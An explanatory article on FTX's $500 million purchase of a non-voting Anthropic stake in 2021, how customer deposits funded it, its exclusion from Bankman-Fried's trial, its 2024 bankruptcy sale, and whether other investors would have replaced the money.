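# FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic, its sale in bankruptcy, and whether the money was replaceable

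## FTX, Anthropic and what it means for money to be replaceable

In October 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency group, best known for its exchange FTX, paid $500 million for a minority stake in Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company less than a year old. The group went bankrupt thirteen months later, and its new managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The resale price does not show whether the money was replaceable, meaning whether somebody else would have given it to Anthropic if Bankman-Fried had not.

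### The two companies

Former employees of OpenAI, the lab that built the language model GPT-3, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

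The founders wanted to study how to make large AI systems reliable and steerable, which is expensive because it requires experimenting on large models. On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first big funding round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic named no venture capital firms among the investors. Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the near term.

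Bankman-Fried's group had two main parts. Alameda Research, which he and several colleagues founded in 2017, was a trading firm that bet its own money on cryptocurrencies. FTX, which he started with Gary Wang in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded with one another. By July 2021 FTX had more than a million users, and investors had just put in $900 million at a valuation of $18 billion, so a $500 million purchase by the group that autumn did not look reckless from outside. But FTX lent Alameda billions of dollars from customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliates filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Lawyers call the bankrupt companies the estate. Managers supervised by the court run it for the benefit of creditors.

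Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider the dangers of advanced AI one of the most important problems, and Anthropic's founders and several of its first investors shared that concern. Bankman-Fried came to the movement as a donor, and the FTX Future Fund, which he funded, had committed $160 million in grants and investments by September 2022.

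### How a company raises money by selling shares

A start-up usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them. Suppose a company's founders hold all 8 million of its shares, and an investor pays the company $20 million for 2 million new ones, or $10 each. The company now has 10 million shares. Multiplying all of them, including the new ones, by the $10 price in this round gives a post-money valuation of $100 million. The investor owns 20 percent of the company. The founders still have 8 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 100 percent to 80 percent. This fall is called dilution.

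A year later the company sells another 2.5 million new shares to a second investor at $20 each, raising $50 million. Its post-money valuation is 12.5 million shares times $20, or $250 million. The first investor still holds 2 million shares. Their value has doubled to $40 million, but they now make up 16 percent of the company instead of 20 percent. Because issuing new shares changes the percentage, a percentage stake in a growing company means little unless it is dated.

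An investor's stake also depends on whether the valuation includes the new money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), gives the example of an investor who offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. The investor gets 20 percent if the $1 million excludes the new money and 25 percent if it includes it.

Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred stock, which converts into common stock on set terms and carries extra rights. If somebody buys the company, preferred stockholders typically get their money before common stockholders do. They may also have a say in who sits on the board. A company and its investors therefore have to agree on more than the price.

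Both purchases in the example are primary investments, because the company issues new shares and receives money it can spend. If the first investor later sells its 2 million shares, which are 16 percent of the company, to a pension fund for $40 million, that is a secondary sale. The investor receives the $40 million and the company receives nothing. Such sales can be awkward to arrange because, as the SEC explains in its guidance for small businesses, shares in private companies often come with legal limits on resale.

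FTX's purchase in 2021 was a primary investment. The estate's sales in 2024 were secondary, so the $1.34 billion went to the estate for its creditors and none of it paid for research at Anthropic. The profit on the shares reflects how Anthropic's value changed between the two dates. The difference FTX made to Anthropic depends on what would have happened without the original $500 million.

### What "replaceable" means

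Effective altruists first used the idea of replaceability to think about careers. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned down her job, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her real effect is smaller than 100 lives saved. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours made this one of its founding arguments, and later apologized for presenting it too simply. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is less than it appears, not how much less. The employer might find nobody else at the same salary, or might have to settle for someone worse. And whoever would have taken the job is free to do something useful elsewhere.

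All three complications also apply to investors. A company that loses one backer may not find another at the same price, or may find one with less money or more demands. If it takes the first backer's money, the investor it would otherwise have turned to can invest in something else.

Governments and development banks study the same problem under the name "additionality," the opposite of replaceability. Money is additional to the extent that nobody else would have supplied it. The UK government's *Additionality Guide* (third edition, October 2008) gives the example of an area that has 8,000 jobs when a public program starts and 20,000 ten years later. If employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the program's effect is 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000, the effect is 15,000 jobs, which is more than the whole visible increase. Similarly, FTX's contribution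 to Anthropic is the difference between how much Anthropic grew after 2021 and how much it would have grown without FTX's money.

An investor's money was replaceable if, without that investor, others would have supplied the same amount by the same date, on terms at least as good for the company. Money can also be partly replaceable. If others would have put up $30 million of a $50 million investment at the same time and on the same terms, then 60 percent of it was replaceable, and the investor's own contribution was the remaining $20 million.

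Whether money was replaceable depends on four things: whether other money would have come at all, by what date, in what amount and on what terms. People who evaluate public investment draw similar distinctions. The UK guide counts an effect as additional if a program causes an activity to happen at all, or to happen earlier, on a larger scale or to a higher standard. The polling firm Ipsos MORI assessed a British program that put public money into venture capital funds and found evidence that the funds had closed sooner and at a larger size than they would have otherwise. The British Business Bank's *VC Catalyst Early Assessment Results* (2017) describes this as "partial" additionality. British International Investment, the UK's development finance institution, also considers terms when it tests its own deals. The OECD's *British International Investment's investor contribution* (2025) explains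 that the institution treats its money as additional if private capital is missing, or if private investors offer too little or offer it on unsuitable terms.

A hypothetical AI lab shows how much the four answers can differ. The lab has 30 researchers, no product and enough cash to last until the end of the year. In January, an investor offers $100 million for 20 percent of the company in non-voting shares, and the founders accept.

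Without that investor, the founders spend the spring visiting venture capital firms, and most decline because the lab has nothing to sell. In October one firm offers $40 million in return for a board seat and a product on the market within a year. The founders sign because they are running out of cash. The lab still gets funded, but nine months later, with less than half as much money and on conditions that the original investor never asked for. It is therefore true both that another investor would have stepped in and that the January investment changed the lab's course.

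The lab might also have raised $10 million by February from people who already knew the founders, or the full $100 million by accepting a lower valuation. The January deal valued the lab at $400 million before the new money and $500 million after it, so $100 million bought a fifth of the company. If investors had valued it at only $200 million beforehand, the same $100 million would have bought a third. Date, amount and terms trade off against one another, so a claim that money was replaceable is incomplete until it specifies all three. Google and Amazon later invested large sums in Anthropic, and what those deals can prove about 2021 depends on which of the four questions one is asking.

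An investor's identity can matter even if someone else would have invested the same amount on the same date. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A, described his approach to AI companies in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care." This strategy assumes the companies would find funding anyway, and its intended benefit is to replace an indifferent shareholder with a safety-minded one. Tallinn told Semafor that he now thinks the plan failed.

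### Why the answer matters

Anthropic has since become one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, and in November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering on record. People who think it has made AI safer may want to give Bankman-Fried's money some of the credit, while those who think it has intensified a dangerous race may want to give the money some of the blame. Both views assume that the $500 million was not fully replaceable. If it was, Anthropic would have had the same resources at the same time without FTX, so FTX neither made Anthropic possible nor sped up AI by funding it. If the money was only partly replaceable, FTX deserves less credit or blame, but not necessarily little, because half of a large effect is still large, as 80,000 Hours has said about careers.

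If other investors would have fully replaced FTX's money, FTX didn't change Anthropic's budget, but it could still have increased total funding for AI. The investors it displaced kept their money and could have spent it on a competing lab. Replaceability also has no bearing on whether FTX wronged its customers. 80,000 Hours illustrates the general point with the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

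Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without FTX. Development finance institutions face a similar problem when they try to show that a project needed them. In *What to Do When You Can’t Prove DFI Additionality* (Center for Global Development, 2020), Charles Kenny and Todd Moss conclude that they usually cannot prove it. Kenny and Moss cite an internal evaluation of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, covering 1996 to 2007. Based on project documents and the views of project staff, the evaluators estimated that only 27 percent of projects needed the corporation's involvement to go ahead, though it could still have improved many of the others. Kenny and Moss also warn that firms seeking subsidized finance have a strong incentive to claim they could not proceed without it. This is a reason to be careful with testimony from anyone who has a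 stake in the answer.

British International Investment deals with the uncertainty by gathering indirect evidence and deciding on the balance of probabilities. According to the OECD, its staff may ask whether private investors have recently made similar deals in the same market, what the company has done to raise money elsewhere, and whether the market is in a downturn. They also consider how commercially attractive the deal looks, because better prospects make it more likely that someone else would have invested. And they ask whether the investment is an outlier, in which case the funding of superficially similar companies is a poor guide. Anthropic was plainly unusual. In October 2021 it was nine months old and had no product on the market, and the $500 million was about four times its Series A. It still had only around 40 employees the following April, when it announced the round that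 included that money.

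## How FTX came to own part of Anthropic

Mutual acquaintances introduced Sam Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They moved in the same technology circles and both worried about the risks of powerful AI, which was part of why Bankman-Fried took an interest in the company. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, takes this account from the New York Times, which interviewed Bankman-Fried while he was serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Bankman-Fried has an obvious interest in being remembered for a good investment, but he was already giving money to AI research before FTX collapsed, so it is believable that concern about AI risk was part of his motive.

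There is less evidence about Amodei's reasons for accepting the investment. In Anthropic's announcement of the funding round, he discussed the research the money would pay for but not his lead investor. It is easier to see why the company wanted money, because its experiments were expensive. Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, who had backed the Series A, invested again. Bankman-Fried must have looked like another investor of the same kind, with far more money.

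### The payment in October 2021

Clifton Bay Investments paid Anthropic $500 million for the stake in October 2021, according to Unchained's report on the bankruptcy estate's February 2024 motion for permission to sell the shares. The Block's report on the same motion also dates the purchase to October 2021.

"FTX's stake" is shorthand, because the exchange itself never held the shares. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the eventual sale, identifies the seller, Clifton Bay, as the former Alameda Research Ventures, the part of Bankman-Fried's trading firm that invested in start-ups. This fits a Slack message shown by prosecutors at his trial, in which Bankman-Fried told colleagues that they had to wire $500 million to Anthropic and that it should come from an Alameda Research Ventures bank account. The shorthand is natural, since Anthropic's announcement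 introduced Bankman-Fried as the chief executive of FTX and did not mention Alameda.

Sources disagree on the date of the investment, but October 2021 is the better date. It comes from the estate, which had taken over the buyer's own records and was describing an asset it wanted to sell. The New York Times also dates the investment to late 2021. *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter from US prosecutors to the trial judge, puts it in April 2022, the month Anthropic announced its Series B, the $580 million funding round that included this money. The prosecutors mentioned the date only in passing, in a letter about a different question, and probably took it from the announcement.

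Clifton Bay ended up with Series B preferred stock, but the gap of about six months leaves it unclear whether it received shares when it paid in October or a right to receive them later. Both arrangements are common. A company can agree a price with its main investor, issue the shares at once, and keep the round open for a few months while smaller investors join on the same terms. It then announces the whole round at the end. Alternatively, the investor can pay under an agreement that converts into shares when the company next sets a price. Investors who pay early in this way often get a discount to compensate them for the wait.

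Neither Unchained nor The Block reports which route Anthropic took, so it is unclear when the price was set. If Anthropic issued the shares at once, Bankman-Fried's group and the founders agreed on a valuation when the company was nine months old. If the money converted later, they may have left the valuation open until 2022. Either way, Anthropic had the cash from October 2021, about six months before an investor who offered money at the time of the announcement.

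### The price and the percentage

Clifton Bay held 44,539,240 Series B shares at about $11.23 each, for a total of about $500 million.

Those shares represented 13.5 percent of the company according to Grigera Naón, who cites the Times, though a figure of about 13.6 percent is also in use. Dividing $500 million by these percentages gives $3.70 billion and $3.68 billion respectively, so Anthropic's post-money valuation was about $3.7 billion, which corresponds to roughly 328 million shares. Subtracting the $580 million of new money shows that investors valued the company at about $3.1 billion before the round.

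Accounts of the deal often give the stake as 8 percent, rounded from the 7.84 percent that the estate reported in its 2024 motion. Clifton Bay had not sold any shares by then, but later funding rounds had diluted its holding. The 7.84 percent is also a "fully diluted" figure, meaning that it counts the shares Anthropic would have to issue if everyone with a right to new shares, such as employees with stock options, used it. Dividing the original $500 million payment by this later percentage gives a valuation of about $6.4 billion, but nobody valued Anthropic at that price in the Series B.

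The other valuation, $4 billion, was already circulating in 2022 and is most likely $3.7 billion rounded to the nearest billion. If $4 billion were exact, $500 million would have bought 12.5 percent of the company, one percentage point less than the Times reported.

### Who put up the $580 million

Anthropic named six investors in its announcement but did not say how much each had invested. Three were Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The others were James McClave, who had also invested in the Series A, and two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison helped run Alameda, and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX. Both later pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried.

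*US Marshals sold the Anthropic stake* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes a Business Insider investigation, reports that Ellison and Singh invested $50 million in Anthropic's Series B and surrendered their shares under their plea deals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that unnamed holders forfeited 4,453,900 Series B shares to the US government. Those shares cost about $50 million at the issue price. Because the round, the amount and the forfeiture all match, the unnamed holders are very likely Ellison and Singh.

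On that basis, the round breaks down as follows.

| Investor | Amount | Series B shares | Portion of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda Research Ventures (now Clifton Bay) | $500 million | 44,539,240 | 86% |
| Ellison and Singh | about $50 million | 4,453,900 | 9% |
| McClave, Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and anyone Anthropic did not name | about $30 million | about 2.7 million | 5% |

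About $550 million of the $580 million, or 95 percent, therefore came from Bankman-Fried's group and two of its executives. The last row is the total minus the other rows, so its figures are only as precise as the $580 million Anthropic announced.

Outside investors put $30 million into the round alongside Bankman-Fried, but they might have invested much more without him. Once one investor has agreed to supply most of a round, the company has less reason to look for others, and it may turn some away to limit dilution. Still, because outsiders supplied only $30 million, replacing FTX's money would have required either raising most of it from investors who were not in the Series B or getting the smaller backers to invest many times more than they did.

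Clifton Bay paid ten times as much as Ellison and Singh and received almost exactly ten times as many shares. If its early payment in October had earned a discount that the two executives didn't get, it would have received more than ten times as many. So either Clifton Bay got no discount for paying early, or Ellison and Singh got the same discount.

Separately from the shares that the bankruptcy estate sold, Ellison and Singh forfeited theirs to the government as part of their criminal cases. The US Marshals Service, which sells property seized in federal cases, sold the forfeited shares to existing Anthropic investors in October 2025 for about $627 million, roughly twelve and a half times what the two had paid. Like the estate's sales in 2024, this was a secondary sale. The price was still secret when Drecksler wrote in September 2026, eight weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus,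 and outside analysts' guesses had ranged from $250 million to $1.1 billion.

According to Drecksler, by the end of June 2026 none of the proceeds from the sale had reached the FTX estate to help repay creditors, and the Justice Department considers the details confidential.

### Shares without votes

Bankman-Fried's group owned more than an eighth of Anthropic and would gain if the company's value rose. But the shares it bought carried no voting rights, so it could not vote on who sat on the board.

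When FTX collapsed in November 2022, people who followed AI safety began asking whether its creditors, or whoever bought the stake from them, might end up in control of Anthropic. The 13.5 percent stake was too small to give its owner control, and the shares carried no votes, so a change of owner had little direct effect on how the founders ran the company.

In 2026, when Anthropic was in a far stronger position to choose its investors than in 2021, it was still willing to have large investors hold shares without votes. Its prospectus from that year describes a class of common stock that has no votes except where the law requires them and that belongs mainly to strategic business partners. These shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic wrote those terms for its stock market listing, so the 2021 deal may have been worded differently.

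The shares' lack of voting rights also affects how replaceable the money was. If other investors in 2021 would have insisted on voting shares, or accepted non-voting shares only at a lower price, Bankman-Fried's money would have been harder to replace than one would expect from the amount alone.

### Where the money came from

At Bankman-Fried's trial, prosecutors set out to prove that he had paid for the stake with FTX customers' money. Their main witness on this was Peter Easton, an accountancy professor at the University of Notre Dame who had examined the FTX group's bank statements, wire records and internal databases. He testified on October 18, 2023. A group of FTX customers later attached the transcript to *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing in the bankruptcy case.

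Easton started from a payment and worked backwards through the accounts. The clearest example is a payment to Modulo Capital, an investment firm, on June 27, 2022, which Easton reproduces from the bank records in *FTX Failure*. At 9:58 a.m., Alameda sent Modulo one dollar to test the connection. Ten minutes later, $50 million of customer money arrived in the same Alameda account. Thirty-one seconds after that, Alameda sent Modulo $49,999,999. Because the two transfers were so close together, the money Modulo received almost certainly belonged to customers.

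Most of the payments were harder to trace because the accounts also contained money from other sources, so Easton calculated the smallest amount that must have come from customers. For example, Alameda paid $300 million to K5 Global, a venture capital firm, from accounts that had received $765 million from customers and $127 million from elsewhere. Even if all $127 million had gone to K5, the remaining $173 million must have come from customers. The true figure might have been higher, but Easton could not determine it from the records.

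Easton described a simpler path for the Anthropic money. Customer money passed through a series of Alameda accounts that accepted FTX customers' deposits. From there, $500 million moved to another Alameda account, which did not hold deposits, and then to Anthropic. This matched the amount in Bankman-Fried's Slack message. Unlike with K5, Easton did not mention any other money mixed into this flow, and he did not need to calculate a minimum.

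By his figures, FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency in June 2022, and the group's bank accounts held $2.3 billion. The $9.0 billion difference had gone to investments, property, payments to insiders and other uses. About one-eighteenth of it went to Anthropic. Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency mining company, had received more than twice as much.

According to Kavuri and colleagues, Bankman-Fried confirmed at the trial that customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares. They had a financial reason to describe his testimony that way, since they were arguing that the shares belonged to customers and were not the estate's to sell. FTX's terms of service stated that customers kept title to their deposits, and the customers reasoned that this gave them a claim on anything bought with those deposits. But they could also quote an earlier court filing in which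 the estate, their opponent in that dispute, said the group's ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds." The prosecution's expert, the estate and the customers all give the same account of where the money came from, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The source of the money may also help explain the size of the investment. An ordinary investor who puts $500 million into a start-up with no product has to use its own capital or persuade the people whose money it manages. Bankman-Fried could draw on deposits whose owners had never agreed to the risk. Other investors may have been just as enthusiastic about Anthropic but unable to invest as much.

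### Why the jury did not hear what the stake was worth

By the time the trial began in October 2023, Anthropic was reportedly raising money from investors including Google and Amazon at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Journalists were pointing out that FTX's stake could help repay its customers. The prosecutors expected the defense to bring this up, and on October 8 they asked the judge, Lewis Kaplan, to keep any evidence of the stake's current value from the jury.

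Prosecutors mainly argued that the profit had no bearing on the charge. Under federal wire fraud law, the crime is complete once someone dishonestly takes another person's money for his own use, whatever happens to the money next. A cashier who takes $1,000 from the till, bets it on a horse and wins has still stolen $1,000. Being sure that the horse would win is no defense either. Prosecutors cited earlier decisions by the federal appeals court in New York on both points. They also reminded Kaplan of his June ruling that an intention to repay the money was legally immaterial.

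The prosecutors added that even if the evidence was slightly relevant, it would do harm, because jurors might acquit if they thought customers would get their money back. Preventing that would require a trial within the trial about what the estate's assets were worth and how much of the losses they would cover. Start-up valuations also rest on guesses about future growth. FTX itself was an example. Investors had valued it at about $18 billion in 2021 and $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were now worth nothing.

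Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied that they wanted the evidence for a different purpose. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* reported their argument that Anthropic's rise was "important context" for Ellison's testimony about his habit of reasoning in terms of expected value. The prosecution had questioned her about this habit and had portrayed his decisions as reckless. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A person who cares only about this number will accept a high chance of losing if the possible gain is big enough.

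This argument is better than simply pointing to the profit, because it responds to something the prosecutors had put before the jury, but it is still weak. The success of one investment is little evidence that it was sensible when he made it, and even less evidence that his judgment was good across dozens of others. To assess his judgment fairly, the jury would also have needed to hear about the investments that failed, which is the long digression the prosecutors had warned about. Even an excellent investment would not have given him permission to use customers' deposits.

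Kaplan sided with the prosecutors. CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* dates his order to October 16, two days before Easton took the stand. The jurors therefore learned that $500 million of customers' money had gone into Anthropic, but not that the shares had become worth much more. In November they convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts.

Bankman-Fried appealed, partly over what the jury had not been allowed to hear. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, when Kaplan denied a separate request for a new trial, as Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reported. The appeals court has since upheld Kaplan's rulings on the evidence. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the judges held that it did not matter whether he believed his customers would ultimately lose nothing, because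 the government did not have to prove that he intended them to lose money. They also found that he had been able to give the jury his own version of events.

The appeals judges also rejected his complaint that the jury should not have heard about the bankruptcies of FTX and Alameda. Jurors therefore knew that the companies had failed but not that one of their investments had done extremely well, an imbalance the prosecutors had tried to limit by promising not to present evidence of how much customers would finally lose in the bankruptcy. Nobody could have given the jury a reliable figure in October 2023 anyway, because the estate had not yet asked for permission to sell the Anthropic shares.

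## What the money paid for at Anthropic

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, with $124 million in the Series A and $580 million in the Series B. Alameda Research Ventures supplied $500 million of that, or 71 percent. Ellison and Singh put in roughly $50 million more, which brought the share from Bankman-Fried's circle to 78 percent. Other investors supplied about $154 million.

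Until early 2023, investors paid for nearly everything Anthropic did, because the company had almost no other income. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that at the start the founders "didn’t have any idea about how we would make money." Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) estimates the company's 2022 revenue at $10 million. That rough figure looks high for a company that had not yet released a product, but even $10 million is less than 2 percent of what investors had put in.

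When Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B in April 2022, it planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. In practice that means clusters of specialized chips, and software to train a model across thousands of them and examine the result. If each of the company's 40 or so employees cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the money would have covered them for 29 years, so most of it must have been meant for computing, later hiring, or a reserve.

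### Staff and computers

Anthropic started 2021 with about a dozen people. According to the technology news site The Information, it had 85 at the beginning of 2023 and 300 later that year. The team roughly doubled in the eight months after the Series B announcement, but it grew fastest in 2023, after FTX had collapsed and other investors had arrived.

Anthropic rented its computers. Amazon said in 2023 that Anthropic had been a customer of its cloud business since 2021. Unlock Blockchain reported that in early 2023 Anthropic also arranged to use Google Cloud's clusters to run and improve its chatbot, Claude. Those clusters contained both graphics processors, the usual chips for training AI, and Google's own TPU chips.

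A company that builds a data center pays for much of it in advance, while one that rents computing power can pay monthly. Cloud providers charge less to customers who commit for a year or more, and a start-up with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank can make that commitment more safely than one with a few months' cash. The FTX money could have helped in this way before Anthropic spent any of it, although the terms of Anthropic's early cloud contracts are not public.

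### Research before and after the payment

Much of the research Anthropic described in its Series B announcement probably did not depend on FTX's money. The money arrived in October 2021, and Anthropic published two of its first major papers that December.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* examined very small language models, with at most two layers, to work out what their parts did. The researchers found components they called induction heads, which look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Training models this small costs very little. A second paper, published in March 2022, presented evidence that similar components explain much of how large models pick up patterns from the text a user gives them.

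The other December paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, needed far more computing. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion. Anthropic must have started this work well before October to have results by December, so the Series A probably paid for most of it.

In April 2022 Anthropic published a method for turning a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant. People compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. Anthropic trained a second model to predict their choices, then trained the assistant to produce answers that the second model scored highly. It released some of the comparisons so that other labs could use them.

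By then Anthropic had had the FTX money for six months, and it is harder to say which investor paid for what. In August 2022 Anthropic described an experiment in which people made nearly 39,000 attempts to get its models to produce harmful answers. In December it published *Constitutional AI*, which replaced some of the human comparisons with judgments by an AI model following a written list of principles. This became one of the company's best-known methods.

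Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, because it wanted to do more safety testing and worried about setting off a race to build more powerful systems. Singh (2026) points out in *Anthropic* that OpenAI started that race anyway when it released ChatGPT in November. By waiting, Anthropic gave up several months of possible sales and publicity, which is much easier for a company that doesn't need the income.

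### What a model cost to train

Anthropic has not published the first Claude's size or training cost. But a rough cost estimate is possible for the 52-billion-parameter model from December 2021, which the company trained on about 400 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ operations

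Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip at the time, could perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, but labs rarely got more than about half of that. At 40 percent, each chip would manage 125 trillion operations a second, so training the model would take a billion seconds of chip time, or about 278,000 hours. Renting an A100 cost between $2 and $4 an hour, so the total would be about $0.6 million to $1.1 million.

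This covers only the final training run, not failed runs, smaller experiments, or pay for the researchers and the people who compared answers. The first Claude may also have been larger, or trained for longer. Still, training it probably cost no more than a small part of the $500 million. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and labs were spending far less on each model in 2022. If the first Claude cost $10 million, that was 2 percent of the FTX money.

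The larger expense was running a lab that could do many experiments at once. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, estimates that of about $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in a more recent year, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and training, $2.9 billion to staff, and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. Anthropic was much smaller in 2022 and had few customers, but the ratio of research computing to staff spending is a starting point for guessing what it spent then.

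### How long the other money would have lasted

Suppose Anthropic had received only the $154 million that did not come from Bankman-Fried's circle. Its monthly spending at the time is not public, so the following figures are assumptions.

Anthropic had 40 employees in April 2022 and 85 in January 2023. An average of 60, at $500,000 a year each, would have cost $2.5 million a month. If Anthropic spent $4.10 on research computing for every $2.90 on staff, as in Epoch AI's later estimate, computing would have cost another $3.5 million, for a total of $6 million a month. If the company had also spent $24 million of its Series A by the end of October 2021, it would have had $130 million left, including the $30 million from outside investors in the Series B.

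Anthropic may have spent more heavily on computing in 2022 than this ratio implies, so the table also shows two higher rates.

| Monthly spending | Money runs out | Finished by then | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | August 2023 | The first Claude, trained and released | None of the work described above |
| $12 million | September 2022 | Training of the first Claude | *Constitutional AI* and the release of Claude |
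| $20 million | May 2022 | The helpful and harmless assistant | Training of the first Claude |

The highest rate is hard to believe as an average for the period. With staff costs unchanged, it would leave $17.5 million a month for computing, enough to rent about 12,000 A100s around the clock at $2 an hour. Meta's research supercomputer, which it presented in January 2022 as one of the fastest in the world, had 6,080 A100s. The middle rate would pay for about 6,500, which is a lot for a company of 60 people but not absurd. The lowest would pay for about 2,400, enough to train the 52-billion-parameter model in five days.

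Anthropic's real spending was therefore probably closer to the first two rows than to the third. On those assumptions, the other investors' money would have been enough to train the first Claude, but at $12 million a month it would have run out within weeks after training ended. Anthropic could then hardly have held the model back for months without finding new investors or cutting costs.

The lowest rate looks too low by 2023, when the company more than tripled its staff. Companies also usually start raising money at least six months before they need it, so if Anthropic had expected to run out in September 2022, it would have been seeking money from investors by that spring.

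### Money still in the bank when FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about twelve and a half months into the period in the example. By then, Anthropic would have spent $99 million of its $704 million at $6 million a month, or $174 million at $12 million a month. Both totals include the $24 million spent before November 2021. Anthropic would still have had between $530 million and $605 million.

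Even at the higher rate, Anthropic had spent only about $20 million more than the other investors had supplied. In accounting terms, most of Bankman-Fried's money was probably still unspent when his companies failed.

The FTX money still made a difference. A company decides how many people to hire and how many chips to rent partly by how long its money will last. Spending $12 million a month is cautious with $704 million, but it would use up $130 million in less than a year, and many managers would slow down. Anthropic could therefore afford some of its spending before November 2022 only because of the FTX money, even if other investors' money would technically have covered the bills.

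The unspent money also protected Anthropic after FTX, its largest shareholder, went bankrupt and could not invest again, in a year that was already bad for technology start-ups. Many charities and researchers lost grants they were counting on from the FTX Future Fund, but Anthropic already had its $500 million and did not have to sell shares in a hurry to replace a backer. It could negotiate with Google, which invested in late 2022, and turn down terms it disliked.

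This protection lost value quickly as AI became more expensive. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told potential investors it would need to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months on a future model called Claude-Next. At that rate, the $500 million that had been an enormous sum for a 40-person lab would last nine months.

### Could Anthropic have had to give the money back?

When FTX failed, some people who followed Anthropic asked whether the estate could demand the $500 million back. On the spending assumptions above, losing it would have left Anthropic with between $30 million and $105 million.

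US bankruptcy law lets an estate claw back certain payments a company made before it failed, so that people who were paid early do not come out ahead of other creditors. One kind of clawback, the preference claim, covers payments of existing debts made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or within a year if the recipient was an insider. It did not apply to Anthropic, which had received the money thirteen months before the bankruptcy, in exchange for new shares rather than as payment of a debt.

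A fraudulent transfer claim was a more realistic threat, because federal law lets an estate challenge payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can win by showing either that the company made the payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. The evidence that customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic stake would have helped with either argument.

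But a recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money up to the value of what it gave in exchange. Anthropic had handed over 44.5 million shares. In October 2021 it had little reason to suspect fraud at a company that professional investors had just valued at $18 billion.

The estate's best argument would have been that the shares were worth less than $500 million at the time. Anthropic had no product, and Bankman-Fried cared about the risks of AI, so he may have been willing to pay more than an ordinary investor would. Others bought into the same round, but several shared his concerns, so their purchases are weaker evidence of a fair market price. A court would have had to judge the shares' value as of the day of the payment, and nobody could have established it precisely.

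The estate did pursue other recipients of FTX's money. In 2023 it asked the court to approve a settlement to recover about $404 million from Modulo Capital, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Modulo had received the money only months before the bankruptcy and evidently still had most of it. The estate also sued the former owners of Embed, a company that processes stock trades. FTX had bought Embed for about $220 million in 2022, and when the estate tried to sell it the following year, the best offer was $1 million.

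If Anthropic's shares had also become worthless, the estate would have had a strong motive to try something similar, but they became one of its most valuable assets. To reclaim the $500 million, the estate would have had to undo the purchase and give up shares it eventually sold for about $1.34 billion, leaving its creditors around $840 million worse off before legal costs.

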